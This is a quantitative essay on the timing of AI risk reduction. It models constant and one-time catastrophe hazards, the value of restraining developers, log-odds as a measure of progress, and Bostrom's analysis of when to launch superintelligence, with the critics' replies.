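A constant exit rate means that the solution is as likely to arrive in the twentieth year as in the first, if neither it nor a catastrophe has happened by then. This might suit a sudden insight or a political agreement, but it suits a long research programme less well, because people have to solve one problem before they can start on the next.

Suppose the exit needs two steps, one after the other, each with a rate of 10% a year. The average wait without a catastrophe is still 20 years. With a hazard of 10% a year, each step, once begun, has a 50% chance of being finished before a catastrophe, so the chance of a safe end is 25%. With a hazard of 5%, the chance for each step is 67% and the chance of a safe end is 44%.

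With more and more steps and the same average wait, the date becomes more predictable, until the exit comes after exactly 20 years.

| How the exit comes, with an average wait of 20 years | Hazard of 10% | Hazard of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| In one step, at any time | 33% | 50% |
| In two steps | 25% | 44% |
| On a fixed date | 14% | 37% |

For the same average wait, a more predictable exit gives a lower chance of avoiding catastrophe, because it is less likely to come early. But halving the hazard helps more when the exit is more predictable. It adds 17 percentage points to that chance if the exit comes in one step, 19 if it comes in two, and 23 if the date is fixed.

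Real progress could involve many stages, including setbacks, and more than one possible ending. *Multi-Absorbing Phase-Type Distributions for Right-Censored Competing Risks Data* (2026) gives general methods for calculating the chance of each ending from any starting stage. These methods are hard to apply to AI because nobody knows what the stages are or how quickly one leads to another.

### Surviving until a fixed date

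If the date of the exit is fixed, the chance of a safe end is e^(−hT), the survival formula from the first section, where T is the number of years until the exit.

| Years until the exit | Hazard of 10% | Hazard of 5% | Gain from halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 61% | 24 points |
| 30 | 5% | 22% | 17 points |
| 100 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 0.7 points |

If the exit is a century away, halving the hazard makes survival about 150 times as likely, but still very unlikely. The gain in percentage points is greatest when the exit is about 14 years away, where halving the hazard raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%. The gain is smaller if the exit is much closer, because little danger remains, or much further away, because catastrophe is likely before the exit even at half the hazard.

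Survival depends only on the product of the hazard h and the wait T, so halving either has the same effect. With an exit due in ten years, a one-year pause that brings the hazard to zero raises survival from 37% to 41% if safety work stays on schedule. If the work runs at half speed during the pause, the exit comes six months late and survival is 39%. If the work stops, the exit comes a year late and survival stays at 37%.

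Any figure for a hundred years at 10% needs caution, because surviving that long would suggest a lower hazard. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* makes the general point that a model with a constant risk of 1/n per period becomes implausible far beyond n periods. At 10% a year, n periods is ten years.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. For humanity to have a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe over the roughly 14 years until then, the hazard would have to average below 0.75% a year. The date counts as an exit only if the preparations succeed, because otherwise a new danger begins in 2040.

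### If there may be no exit

The examples so far have assumed that a solution exists. Cappelen and colleagues, whose argument for a lasting hazard is described in the first section, give reasons to doubt this. Suppose someone thinks the exit rate is either 5% or zero, with equal probability.

| | If an exit exists | If none exists | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard of 10% | 33% | 0% | 17% |
| Hazard of 5% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
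| Gain from halving the hazard | 17 points | 0 | 8 points |

The doubt halves the gain because it halves the chance that an exit exists. If someone thought the chance of an exit was only one in ten, the gain would still be 1.7 points. A person would have to be certain that no exit exists to conclude that lowering the hazard has no effect on ultimate survival.

Replacing this uncertainty with an average exit rate of 2.5% would overstate the benefit of a lower hazard. The chance of a safe end would be 20% at the higher hazard and 33% at the lower one, a gain of 13 points when the true gain is 8. Surviving longer improves the chance of reaching a slow exit, but it can't lead to a safe end if there is no exit.

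Doubt that an exit exists should also grow if years go by without a solution. After 20 years with neither an exit nor a catastrophe, someone who first put the chance that an exit exists at 50% should lower it to 27%. This holds for any hazard, as long as it is the same whether or not an exit exists.

A different route is especially valuable when the known route might not exist. Suppose governments might agree on a permanent ban, at an independent rate of 5% a year, whether or not alignment is solvable. The chance of a safe end would rise from 17% to 42%, a gain of 25 percentage points, while halving the hazard adds only 8. If there is only a 50% chance that the ban is possible at all, the gain is still 12.5 points. Doubling the speed of alignment research adds no more than halving the hazard does, because it helps only if alignment is solvable.

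Whether a ban could really have a rate of 5% a year is a political question that the formula can't answer.

Others are more confident that the hazard can be ended, but expect this to take a long time. *Duration of the time of perils* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. His reasons include cheap detection and sterilisation against biological threats, and local production that would let industry recover after a disaster.

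If ending the hazard took 300 years on average, the exit rate would be about 0.33% a year. With a yearly hazard of 10%, the chance of ending it before a catastrophe would be 3%, and halving the hazard would raise that chance to 6%. With a yearly hazard of 0.1%, the chance would be 77%. A distant exit is therefore a good reason for optimism only if the hazard is already low in the meantime.

### A race with uncertain dates

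An entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy applied this kind of reasoning to AI, using dates from a survey. It started from an earlier model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps that would all have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's model doesn't include when the steps happen, so it can't represent the possibility that people solve alignment before the final step.

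The new model treated the problem as a race between a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, and an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war. It took the possible dates from a 2022 survey of people concerned about AI risk and simulated the race thousands of times. The probabilities of the individual steps stayed at their average values, so that any change in the result would come from the timing.

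In the survey, the median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and the median date for solving alignment was 2060. Although the median for alignment was later, about 20% of the responses put alignment before the catastrophe, and a simulation that draws from all the responses includes those cases. Allowing for the timing lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%.

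That is a fall of about a third, but the total risk to humanity falls by less. In some of the simulated futures, AI doesn't cause a catastrophe only because another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a permanent totalitarian government, happens first.

In the model, inventing advanced AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halves the risk. Each year of delay raises the chance of a good future with AI by about 0.1 percentage points, though the author had little confidence in this figure. It is far below the 3.3 points in the earlier example, partly because the starting risk is so much lower, which leaves fewer bad outcomes for a delay to prevent.

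All this comes from a survey by someone who said they had no expertise in survey design and later found some of the questions ambiguous. The model is more useful for showing how much timing matters than for its exact percentages.

Its main simplification is to assume that people solve alignment in one step, after which the risk from out-of-control AI is zero. The author thought this probably didn't describe well what will happen, and suggested that humanity might be content with reducing the risk to a tolerable level. An exploratory version also let people prevent the catastrophe with a test that revealed whether an AI system was aligned before anyone exposed it to dangerous situations. Adding this test made a safe outcome considerably more likely.

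The model also assumes that solving alignment is mainly a matter of time, so the simulation moves closer to a solution every year, even in years when no one does any safety work. If progress depends more on money or skilled researchers, a delay will help only if it also brings more of either to the problem.

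## Does each further reduction matter more than the last?

If the exit rate is fixed, equal cuts in the hazard are worth more the lower the hazard already is. In the example from the previous section, halving the hazard from 10% to 5% a year adds 17 percentage points to the chance of a safe end, and removing the other 5% adds another 50. This increasing value is the correct part of the all-or-nothing view, which holds that a measure is worth little unless it ends the danger completely.

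Suppose ten developers each add 1% a year to the hazard, and the exit rate is 5% a year.

| Developers restrained | Remaining hazard | Chance of a safe end | Added by the latest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 33.3% | |
| 1 | 9% | 35.7% | 2.4 points |
| 3 | 7% | 41.7% | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 5% | 50.0% | 4.5 points |
| 7 | 3% | 62.5% | 6.9 points |
| 9 | 1% | 83.3% | 11.9 points |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 16.7 points |

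Restraining a developer changes the outcome only if that developer would have caused a catastrophe and no other developer causes one later. Both conditions become more likely as the number of active developers falls.

1. With ten active, the chance that a particular one causes the catastrophe is 1/15, or 6.7%. If that developer stops, the other nine are still active, and the chance of a safe end from there is 35.7%. The gain is 35.7% of 6.7 points, or 2.4 points.
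2. With only one active, the chance that it causes the catastrophe is 1/6, or 16.7%. If it stops, nobody else can cause one, so the gain is the full 16.7 points.

The gains rise more steeply when the exit rate is lower. At an exit rate of 50% a year, the first restraint adds 1.4 percentage points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever and the tenth adds 2.0, so the order hardly matters. At 1% a year, the first adds 0.9 points and the tenth adds 50. At zero, only the tenth adds anything. The all-or-nothing view is therefore exactly right only if there is no exit, and nearly right if the exit rate is very low compared with the hazard.

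### Early cuts make later ones worth more

The tenth developer's restraint is worth so much only because nine others have already held back. The developers in the example are identical, so any of them could be first or last.

Suppose five of the developers are in one country and five in another. If only one country restrains its developers, the chance of a safe end rises by 17 points. If both do, it rises by 67 points, twice the sum of their separate gains. The two measures are complements, because each makes the other more valuable.

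This still holds if the second country acts much later.

| | Second country never acts | Second country acts after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| First country does nothing | 33% | 37% |
| First country acts now | 50% | 68% |

The second country's measure adds 18 points if the first country has already acted, but only 4 if it has not. The first country's measure makes humanity more likely to avoid catastrophe during the ten years before the second acts, and it lets the second measure remove all the remaining hazard instead of half. Although the first measure leaves half the hazard in place, it adds 17 points if the second country never acts and 31 if it acts ten years later.

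### Later cuts may also cost more

*Strategic Risk Reduction* (2026), an economic analysis of how to protect against a possible loss, assumes that each further cut in the probability of the loss costs more than the one before. This may be true of AI, because the most cautious developers will probably agree to restraint first and the last holdout may be a hostile government. If costs rise quickly enough, the early cuts can be better value even though they achieve less.

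In the ten-developer example, restraining the tenth developer is worth seven times as much as restraining the first. If each developer costs 24% more to restrain than the previous one, the tenth also costs about seven times as much, so the two are equally good value. If costs rise faster, restraining the first is better value.

One measure can also make another easier or harder to carry out. *Strategic Risk Reduction* calls two kinds of protection technological complements if doing more of one makes the other cheaper. It applies the term to lowering the chance of a loss and lowering its severity, but the term also fits two steps in restraining AI. Inspectors who learn to monitor chips at the first five developers may find the next five easier to monitor. But the remaining developers may demand more to stop, because they would be giving up a larger share of the market.

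If costs don't rise at all, judging measures one at a time can be a mistake. Suppose restraining each developer costs as much as society would pay for 5 points of safety. Each of the first five restraints adds less than 5 points, so none of them seems worthwhile. Stopping after five would be worse than doing nothing, because it would cost the equivalent of 25 points and gain only 17. But restraining all ten developers would gain 67 points for the equivalent of 50, which is well worth the cost.

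In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Martin and Pindyck also warn against judging large measures separately, but for the opposite reason. They study catastrophes that leave people alive but poorer. In their simplest example, each of two catastrophes is certain to halve consumption at a future date unless society pays to avert it. Society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert one, but only 60%, not 80%, to avert both. If each costs 35% to avert, society should avert only one, even though averting either looks worthwhile on its own.

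The second catastrophe is worth less to avert because, once the first is averted, people expect to be richer and would suffer less from a further loss. If there had been only one catastrophe, society would have given up just 33% to avert it. So other dangers raise the value of averting a survivable catastrophe, at least under the usual economic assumption that losses hurt poorer people considerably more. But if a catastrophe would permanently end human survival or control, other dangers of the same kind lower the value of averting it, because one of them may happen instead. Increasing returns therefore apply to existential catastrophes from AI, but not necessarily to accidents from which societies recover.

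### Measuring progress in log-odds

Equal cuts in the hazard become more valuable as it falls, but equal proportional cuts do not. The reason is easiest to see with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. With an exit rate s and a hazard h,

odds of a safe end = s/h

Halving the hazard always doubles these odds. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling is a step of the same size, called a bit if the logarithm is base 2.

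| Hazard, with an exit rate of 5% | Odds | Log-odds | Chance of a safe end | Gain from the latest halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 to 8 | −3 bits | 11% | |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −2 | 20% | 9 points |
| 10% | 1 to 2 | −1 | 33% | 13 points |
| 5% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% | 17 points |
| 2.5% | 2 to 1 | +1 | 67% | 17 points |
| 1.25% | 4 to 1 | +2 | 80% | 13 points |
| 0.625% | 8 to 1 | +3 | 89% | 9 points |

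Halving the hazard helps most in percentage points when the odds are close to even, but every halving counts the same in log-odds. Ending the hazard completely would count as an infinite gain in log-odds, because no number of halvings brings it to zero.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed log-odds as a measure of success in a post of April 2022. He thought survival was practically out of reach, and suggested that people should instead try to help humanity "die with dignity". He measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, so a project that doubled a tiny chance would earn one bit even if the chance still rounded to 0%. (He published the post on 1 April and left readers to decide how much of it was a joke.)

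The reply *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that people should maximise the log-odds, but argues that the attitude Yudkowsky recommends, dying with dignity, is demotivating and so a poor way to improve the odds.

Log-odds let people agree on the value of a measure even when they disagree about humanity's prospects. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of a safe end at 80% and a pessimist puts it at 1%, because they disagree about how soon people will solve alignment. If a measure halves the hazard, the optimist's figure rises to 89% and the pessimist's to 2%. The optimist's gain is about nine times the pessimist's in percentage points, but both gains are one bit in log-odds.

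They would no longer agree if the pessimist doubted that an exit exists. In the previous section's example, with a 50% chance that no exit exists, halving the hazard from 10% to 5% raises the chance of a safe end from 17% to 25%. The odds rise from 1:5 to 1:3, a gain of only 0.74 bits. Further halvings add less and less, because the chance of a safe end can't exceed 50% unless the hazard ends altogether.

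Proportional cuts are also a natural unit if a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes, 2021) describes a model that multiplies the chance that a disaster begins by the chance that it then spreads, and so on through the later stages. Halving any of these chances halves the result. If a dangerous AI incident has to escape detection and then spread, better detection and better defences could each halve the hazard. Together they would cut it to a quarter, a gain of two bits.

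### When to maximise probability and when log-odds

A final decision should maximise the probability of survival. Suppose one policy gives a known 10% chance of survival. Another depends on an unknown fact, and is equally likely to give a 1% chance or a 30% chance. The second policy gives a 15.5% chance overall, so it is better for anyone who just wants humanity to survive. But its average log-odds are −3.9 bits, compared with −3.2 for the first policy, so someone who maximised average log-odds would wrongly choose the first.

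The answer would also depend on when that person did the calculation. A 15.5% chance is worth −2.4 bits if they take the logarithm before learning the unknown fact. If they learn the fact first, the average falls to −3.9 bits, although humanity's prospects are no worse. They would therefore have a reason to avoid learning it, even though avoiding it is unlikely to help anyone survive.

Log-odds work better than percentage points for judging one contribution to a long effort. Suppose the odds of survival start at 1 to 1,000, and ten projects each double them. The first project raises the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, and the tenth raises it by 17, to 51%. The ten contributed equally, since each doubled the odds and the total would be the same in any order. Someone who looked only at percentage points might reject each early project as too small and never reach the stage where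 the gains are large.

This argument holds only if the other nine projects are realistic. If the first is the only one that ever happens, it is worth 0.1 points, and counting it as a whole bit overstates its value. The same gain in log-odds is a step toward probable survival only if enough other projects follow.

### When a partial cut achieves less than it seems to

Restraining five of ten identical developers removes half the hazard only if the other five carry on as before. If they instead hire the researchers, win the customers and buy the chips that the restrained developers give up, part of the hazard moves to them.

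| Share of the removed hazard that moves elsewhere | Total hazard | Chance of a safe end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% |
| 40% | 7% | 42% |
| 60% | 8% | 38% |
| 100% | 10% | 33% |
| 120% | 11% | 31% |

Displacement of 40% cuts the measure's benefit from 17 points to 8. Above 100%, the measure does harm, which could happen if most of the work moved to less careful developers. For instance, if 80% of the work moved to developers in whose hands it was one and a half times as dangerous, the move would add 120% of the hazard that the measure removed.

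Displacement also makes restraining the last developer more valuable. If 40% of the removed hazard always moves to whoever is still active, restraining nine of the ten developers gives a 52% chance of a safe end, and restraining the tenth adds the remaining 48 percentage points. Without displacement, restraining the tenth adds 17. A single developer might not be able to absorb so much work, and then less of the hazard would move. But if most of it can move, the case for restraining everyone is stronger than it appears from the first table.

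The effect can also go the other way. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, described in the first section, rivals slow down somewhat when one laboratory holds back, because they have less reason to race. So restraining one laboratory lowers the hazard by more than that laboratory's own share. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the rivals mainly want to stay ahead or to serve customers the restrained laboratory no longer serves.

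A measure may also restrain the developers who add the least risk. Suppose the five most careful developers each add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly hazard and the other five each add 1.6. If only the careful ones sign a voluntary agreement to stop, the hazard falls only from 10% to 8%, even if none of the risk they were adding moves elsewhere. The chance of a safe end is then 38%. It would be 71% if the five careless ones stopped instead.

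### Half a measure or a chance of a whole one

Whether to accept a partial cut depends on how much it achieves at the current yearly risk and whether further cuts can follow. Suppose a government can either restrain five of the ten developers now or hold out for an agreement that would restrain all ten at once. To make the choice as hard as possible, suppose also that accepting the partial measure rules out any further cuts.

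The partial measure gives a 50% chance of a safe end. Holding out gives 100% if the full agreement succeeds and 33% if it fails. The two are equal if the full agreement has a 25% chance of success, so holding out is better only if its chance is higher than that. In general, for a measure that would halve the hazard,

chance of success needed to justify holding out = s/(2s + h)

With the hazard still at 10%, the required chance is 8% if the exit rate is 1% a year, and 40% if it is 20%. The less likely people are to find an exit in time, the lower the chance of success they should accept in an attempt to end the hazard at once.

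Displacement makes the partial measure less useful, so holding out for the full agreement requires a lower chance of success. If 40% of the removed hazard moves to other developers, the required chance falls from 25% to 12.5%. An incomplete full agreement has the opposite effect. If secret projects would keep the hazard at 2% even under the agreement, success would bring the chance of a safe end to only 71%, and the required chance would rise from 25% to 44%.

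However, a partial measure need not rule out a full one. Suppose the full agreement has a 40% chance of success if the government holds out for it, which gives a 60% chance of a safe end. The partial measure does as well if it leaves a 20% chance of restraining the other five soon afterwards, so it could halve the chance of a complete solution and still be no worse than holding out. If the chance of restraining the other five stayed at 40%, the chance of a safe end would be 70%. How partial measures affect the chance of a complete one is a political question, which a later section discusses.

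## If the danger lies in the launch itself, how long is it worth waiting?

In the models so far, the danger from AI recurs every year. If it comes instead from launching the first superintelligence, a one-time transition risk, delay can lower that risk by giving people time to make the system safer. But other dangers that a safe superintelligence could help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue during the delay.

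### When to stop waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this choice. Let r be the risk that a launch today would end in catastrophe, and k the proportion by which a year of safety work lowers that risk. Let m be the background hazard, which is the yearly chance of a catastrophe from other causes.

1. Humanity survives t years of waiting with probability e^(−mt).
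2. By then the transition risk has fallen to r × e^(−kt).
3. The chance that both the wait and the launch go well is e^(−mt) × (1 − r × e^(−kt)).
4. Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer, at a rate of k times the current transition risk. It also exposes humanity to the background hazard, which costs m times the chance that a launch would have gone well.
5. The gain exceeds the cost until the transition risk has fallen to

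m/(k + m)

Suppose the transition risk is 20% today and safety work lowers it by 10% a year. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is after about 30 years, when the transition risk has fallen to 1%. Waiting until then raises the chance of success from 80% to 96%. With a background hazard of 1% a year, the best time is after about 8 years, when the transition risk is 9%, and waiting raises the chance of success only to 84%.

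| Years of delay | Success with a background hazard of 0.1% | Success with a background hazard of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 84% |
| 20 | 95% | 80% |
| 30 | 96% | 73% |
| 50 | 95% | 61% |

Most of the benefit of waiting comes early. At the lower hazard, the first 8 years bring 10 of the 16 points, and waiting 20 years too long loses only about one point. At the higher hazard, waiting 20 years is no better than launching at once, and waiting 50 years is much worse.

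If safety work makes no progress, k is zero and the formula gives a threshold of 100%. Humanity should then launch at once, however dangerous the system is, because the background hazard would otherwise eventually destroy it. This is the reverse of the futility argument in the first section, and it relies on the same premise that the hazard never ends. If people instead had a yearly chance of ending the hazard without superintelligence, and that chance equalled the hazard, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving with no launch. A launch with a risk above 50% would then be a mistake.

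### Whose background hazard?

The right value of m depends on whose survival counts. A government that fears a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war may use that figure, even if the yearly chance of human extinction is only 0.1%. In the example, it would launch after 8 years instead of 30. Launching that early lowers humanity's chance of success from 96% to 90%. Individuals who care only about their own survival would launch even sooner, because they also count the risk of dying from illness or old age.

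Publishing a new safety method does harm only if, without it, something else would have stopped the government from launching, such as a ban or a more careful developer getting there first. If the method cut the transition risk from 15% to 5%, the government would launch immediately, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk reached 1%. But without the method, the government would launch about five years later, at a higher risk of 9%.

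### If the risk falls by the same amount each year

In the model, each year of safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. Some people instead expect it to remove the same number of percentage points. Suppose the transition risk is 50% today and falls by one percentage point a year, so that people solve alignment in 50 years. Waiting is then worthwhile for as long as one percentage point exceeds m times the chance of a good launch.

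On Toby Ord's estimates, that holds for the full 50 years. His figures for nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural disasters add up to about 0.003% a year. His estimates for engineered pandemics and other dangerous technologies come to about 8% over the century, or less than 0.1% a year. Humanity would have about a 95% chance of reaching the launch and would then face no transition risk.

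However, lowering the risk from 50% to 49% is probably much easier than lowering it from 2% to 1%, because researchers solve the easiest problems first. A growing number of researchers could make up for this, and their work may become more relevant as they get closer to the systems that matter. But the number of researchers might have to grow exponentially to keep the risk falling steadily.

If the risk also falls by one point in the first year but then keeps falling by the same proportion, about 2% a year, it is still 18% after 50 years. With a background hazard of 0.1%, the best wait is then about 118 years, which gives an 85% chance of success. The two assumptions give almost the same risk for next year, so early experience wouldn't show which is right.

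The order in which technologies arrive also matters. If a safe superintelligence comes first, it could help humanity handle engineered viruses or dangerous nanotechnology. Delaying it means giving up that help unless governments also slow down the other technologies.

### The case for accepting a high risk

Bostrom asks instead how to give people alive today the longest and best lives. He compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation for someone with severe heart disease. The patient could die in surgery, but is likely to die soon without it. Humanity's starting point is also dangerous, since about 170,000 people die every day.

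The simplest version of Bostrom's model has only two options, launching now and never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy as long as

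(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

The 97% also depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as one next year. If people value each year of life 3% less for every year they have to wait for it, the threshold falls to 44%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises to 72%.

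In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable based on this model. He meant only that launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below that level, and the model leaves out many other things that matter.

### How long should people alive now wait?

Bostrom next allows for delay. The calculation is like Binder's, but the cost of waiting is that people die of ordinary causes before they can benefit. Writing m₀ for the yearly chance of death before the launch and m₁ for the chance after a successful one, the best time to launch is when the transition risk has fallen to

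(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

The constant yearly chance of death, m₀, is 2.5%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 years. The table, from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows the best delay for different starting risks.

| Yearly fall in the transition risk | Risk of 20% now | Risk of 50% now | Risk of 95% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
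| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | 17 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

(The forum version gives 14.3 years instead of 31 in the last column. A commenter identified this as a typing error, and the formula gives 31.4 years.)

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it is soon so low that waiting longer isn't worth the deaths that would occur in the meantime. If it falls by 0.1% a year, most people would die before the launch became much safer. Waiting longest makes sense at rates in between, when progress is fast enough to justify the wait but takes a while to lower the risk.

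The short waits depend heavily on the assumption that each person has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only 0.8% of 8 billion. This lower current rate is consistent with an average of 40 remaining years because most people now alive will die decades from now. Assuming a constant 2.5% moves many of those deaths into the next few years and makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be.

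The best delay depends heavily on the assumed death rate. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 8 months if 2.5% of people die each year, but nearly 11 years if 0.8% do. The true figure would be a little lower than 11 years because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Still, Bostrom's conclusion that people should launch almost at once in this case comes largely from how he simplifies mortality.

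### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom also varies what people want from their extra years. The next table uses a transition risk that falls by 10% a year, and each row adds an assumption to the row above.

| What people value | Best delay at a 20% risk | Best delay at a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
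| Life after the launch twice as much | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Extra years less as lives get longer | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting later years favours waiting, because most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries ahead, while a failed launch would kill people soon. If life after the launch would be far better, discounting can instead favour launching earlier, because impatient people want that better life sooner. Risk aversion about years of life makes people more cautious about launching. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once.

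Even the cautious choice leaves a high chance of catastrophe. Under the assumptions in the last row, the risk at launch is still about 18% if it started at 20%, and about 21% if it started at 50%. If safety work lowers the risk by 50% a year, people wait until it falls to about 4%. A person who also cared about future generations would have a strong reason to keep waiting.

Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than young, comfortable people should. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore tends to shorten the best delay.

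The best delay would be much longer if living past about 70 added little to a person's life. Bostrom rejects the idea that it adds little because he thinks this confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year to spend the rest of it in excellent health.

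### Pausing with the finished system

Safety work may progress much faster once researchers have the actual system to study. They can test it in controlled conditions, change it directly and use it to help with the research. In one of Bostrom's examples, the transition risk falls by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that.

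At these rates, a 20% risk falls to about 14% after 3.6 months and 10% after 1.3 years. Five more years bring it down only to 8%. The best pause is 1.3 years, just before progress slows sharply. It is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, and 6.3 years if the risk starts at 80% or more.

This leads Bostrom to favour moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing before its full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose developers would normally need five more years to build the system, during which safety work would lower a 20% risk by 5% a year. In the model, it would be better to have the system today, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before it would normally have been finished. Safety work would remove nearly half of the risk in the first 1.3 years with the system, compared with about 23% in the five years without it.

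The advice to hurry holds only if safety work progresses faster at the end and developers are willing to pause between finishing the system and launching it. Without a pause, the risk would be 20% if they hurried and about 15% if they took the five years. A company could pause alone while it remained ahead, but Bostrom says the current lead is only a few months. After that, the pause would depend on competitors or governments.

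Bostrom's rates of progress are also guesses, based on the plausible idea that the real system is easier to study than an imagined one. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, partly because capability might jump when it ends.

The best length for the pause also depends on how dangerous the world is while we wait. If nearly finished AI helped people make biological weapons or provoked a war, waiting would be more dangerous. With a 20% starting risk, doubling the ordinary death rate shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

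Medical progress, by contrast, lengthens the best pause. If ordinary medicine lowered the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause for a 50% starting risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discounted the future less. A breakthrough could justify a delay even before it arrived, because people who expected to live much longer would have time to wait.

### Waiting for test results

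The delays above assume that people know the risk. In another model, Bostrom has them start with seven equally likely values for the risk, from 1% to 99%. Safety work lowers the risk over time, and people run a new test each time it has fallen by another fifth. Passing or failing a test changes how dangerous they think the system is, but doesn't make them certain.

The best choice is then a rule for responding to evidence instead of a fixed date. With the rates of progress described above, people following this rule wait an average of 1.4 years to launch a system with a true starting risk of 1%, and 8.9 years to launch one with a risk of 99%. They can't tell the two apart at first, so they wait more than a year even for the safer one.

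Testing lengthens the average delay in that example from 3.9 years to just over 5, and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another example, where safety work stays productive for longer, testing shortens the delay from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom counts both as improvements, the second because people reach the benefits sooner. Someone who mainly wanted to prevent extinction would see the second as a loss.

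Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge act on the results. A company that has already decided when to launch would gain no safety from learning that its system had failed a test.

### Objections and replies

The most disputed choice in Bostrom's work is to count only people alive now. In his calculations, human extinction is bad because it cuts short existing people's lives, and the loss of all later generations doesn't count as a further harm. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this especially striking because Bostrom's earlier work helped to establish longtermism.

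Häggström accepts that Bostrom states the restriction openly, but worries that it lets him disown reckless conclusions that others will take as advice. In the forum discussion, Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the restricted view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more complex moral view, and that working out its consequences is a normal way to do philosophy. He had also planned to analyse the choice from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but left that for possible future work.

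Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, argued that the restriction largely decides the answer in advance. If the goal is very long life for the present generation and only AI can provide it, he reasoned, then accepting a huge risk is almost automatic. He added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations, but said this was very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

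Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the delays and showed that even a little concern for the future can greatly lengthen the wait. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, people who care only about their own lives would wait 8 months and could expect to live about 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for later generations, leaving about 1,000 years, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

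This result seriously weakens the case for launching early, because the best date for people alive now is only slightly better for them than much later dates, which are far safer for everyone who might come after. The recalculation uses Bostrom's figure for the death rate, 2.5% a year. At today's lower rate, people alive now would lose even less by waiting.

Another objection is that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They may want their children to flourish or humanity to continue, even if that makes their own lives shorter or less pleasant. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but thinks it may roughly cancel out, since young people who could wait also care about parents who can't. Häggström points out that this leaves out anyone not yet born. He also thinks most people would turn down living to 1,000 if it meant accepting even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in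 2030.

Häggström's other complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Replying to a similar objection on the forum, Bostrom said that analysing the consequences of a choice does not settle who should make it. A patient can use a surgeon's estimate of the risks and still refuse the operation. But the comparison is limited, because one patient's refusal doesn't stop anyone else's treatment, while a launch would put everyone at risk.

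Bostrom's definition of the risk raises another difficulty, because a footnote allows it to mean the expected share of the population that dies. A 97% chance that everybody dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living to 1,400. A commenter argued that most people would find the second option horrifying, and that the first is worse because it may leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the simple model ignores fairness, and that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match.

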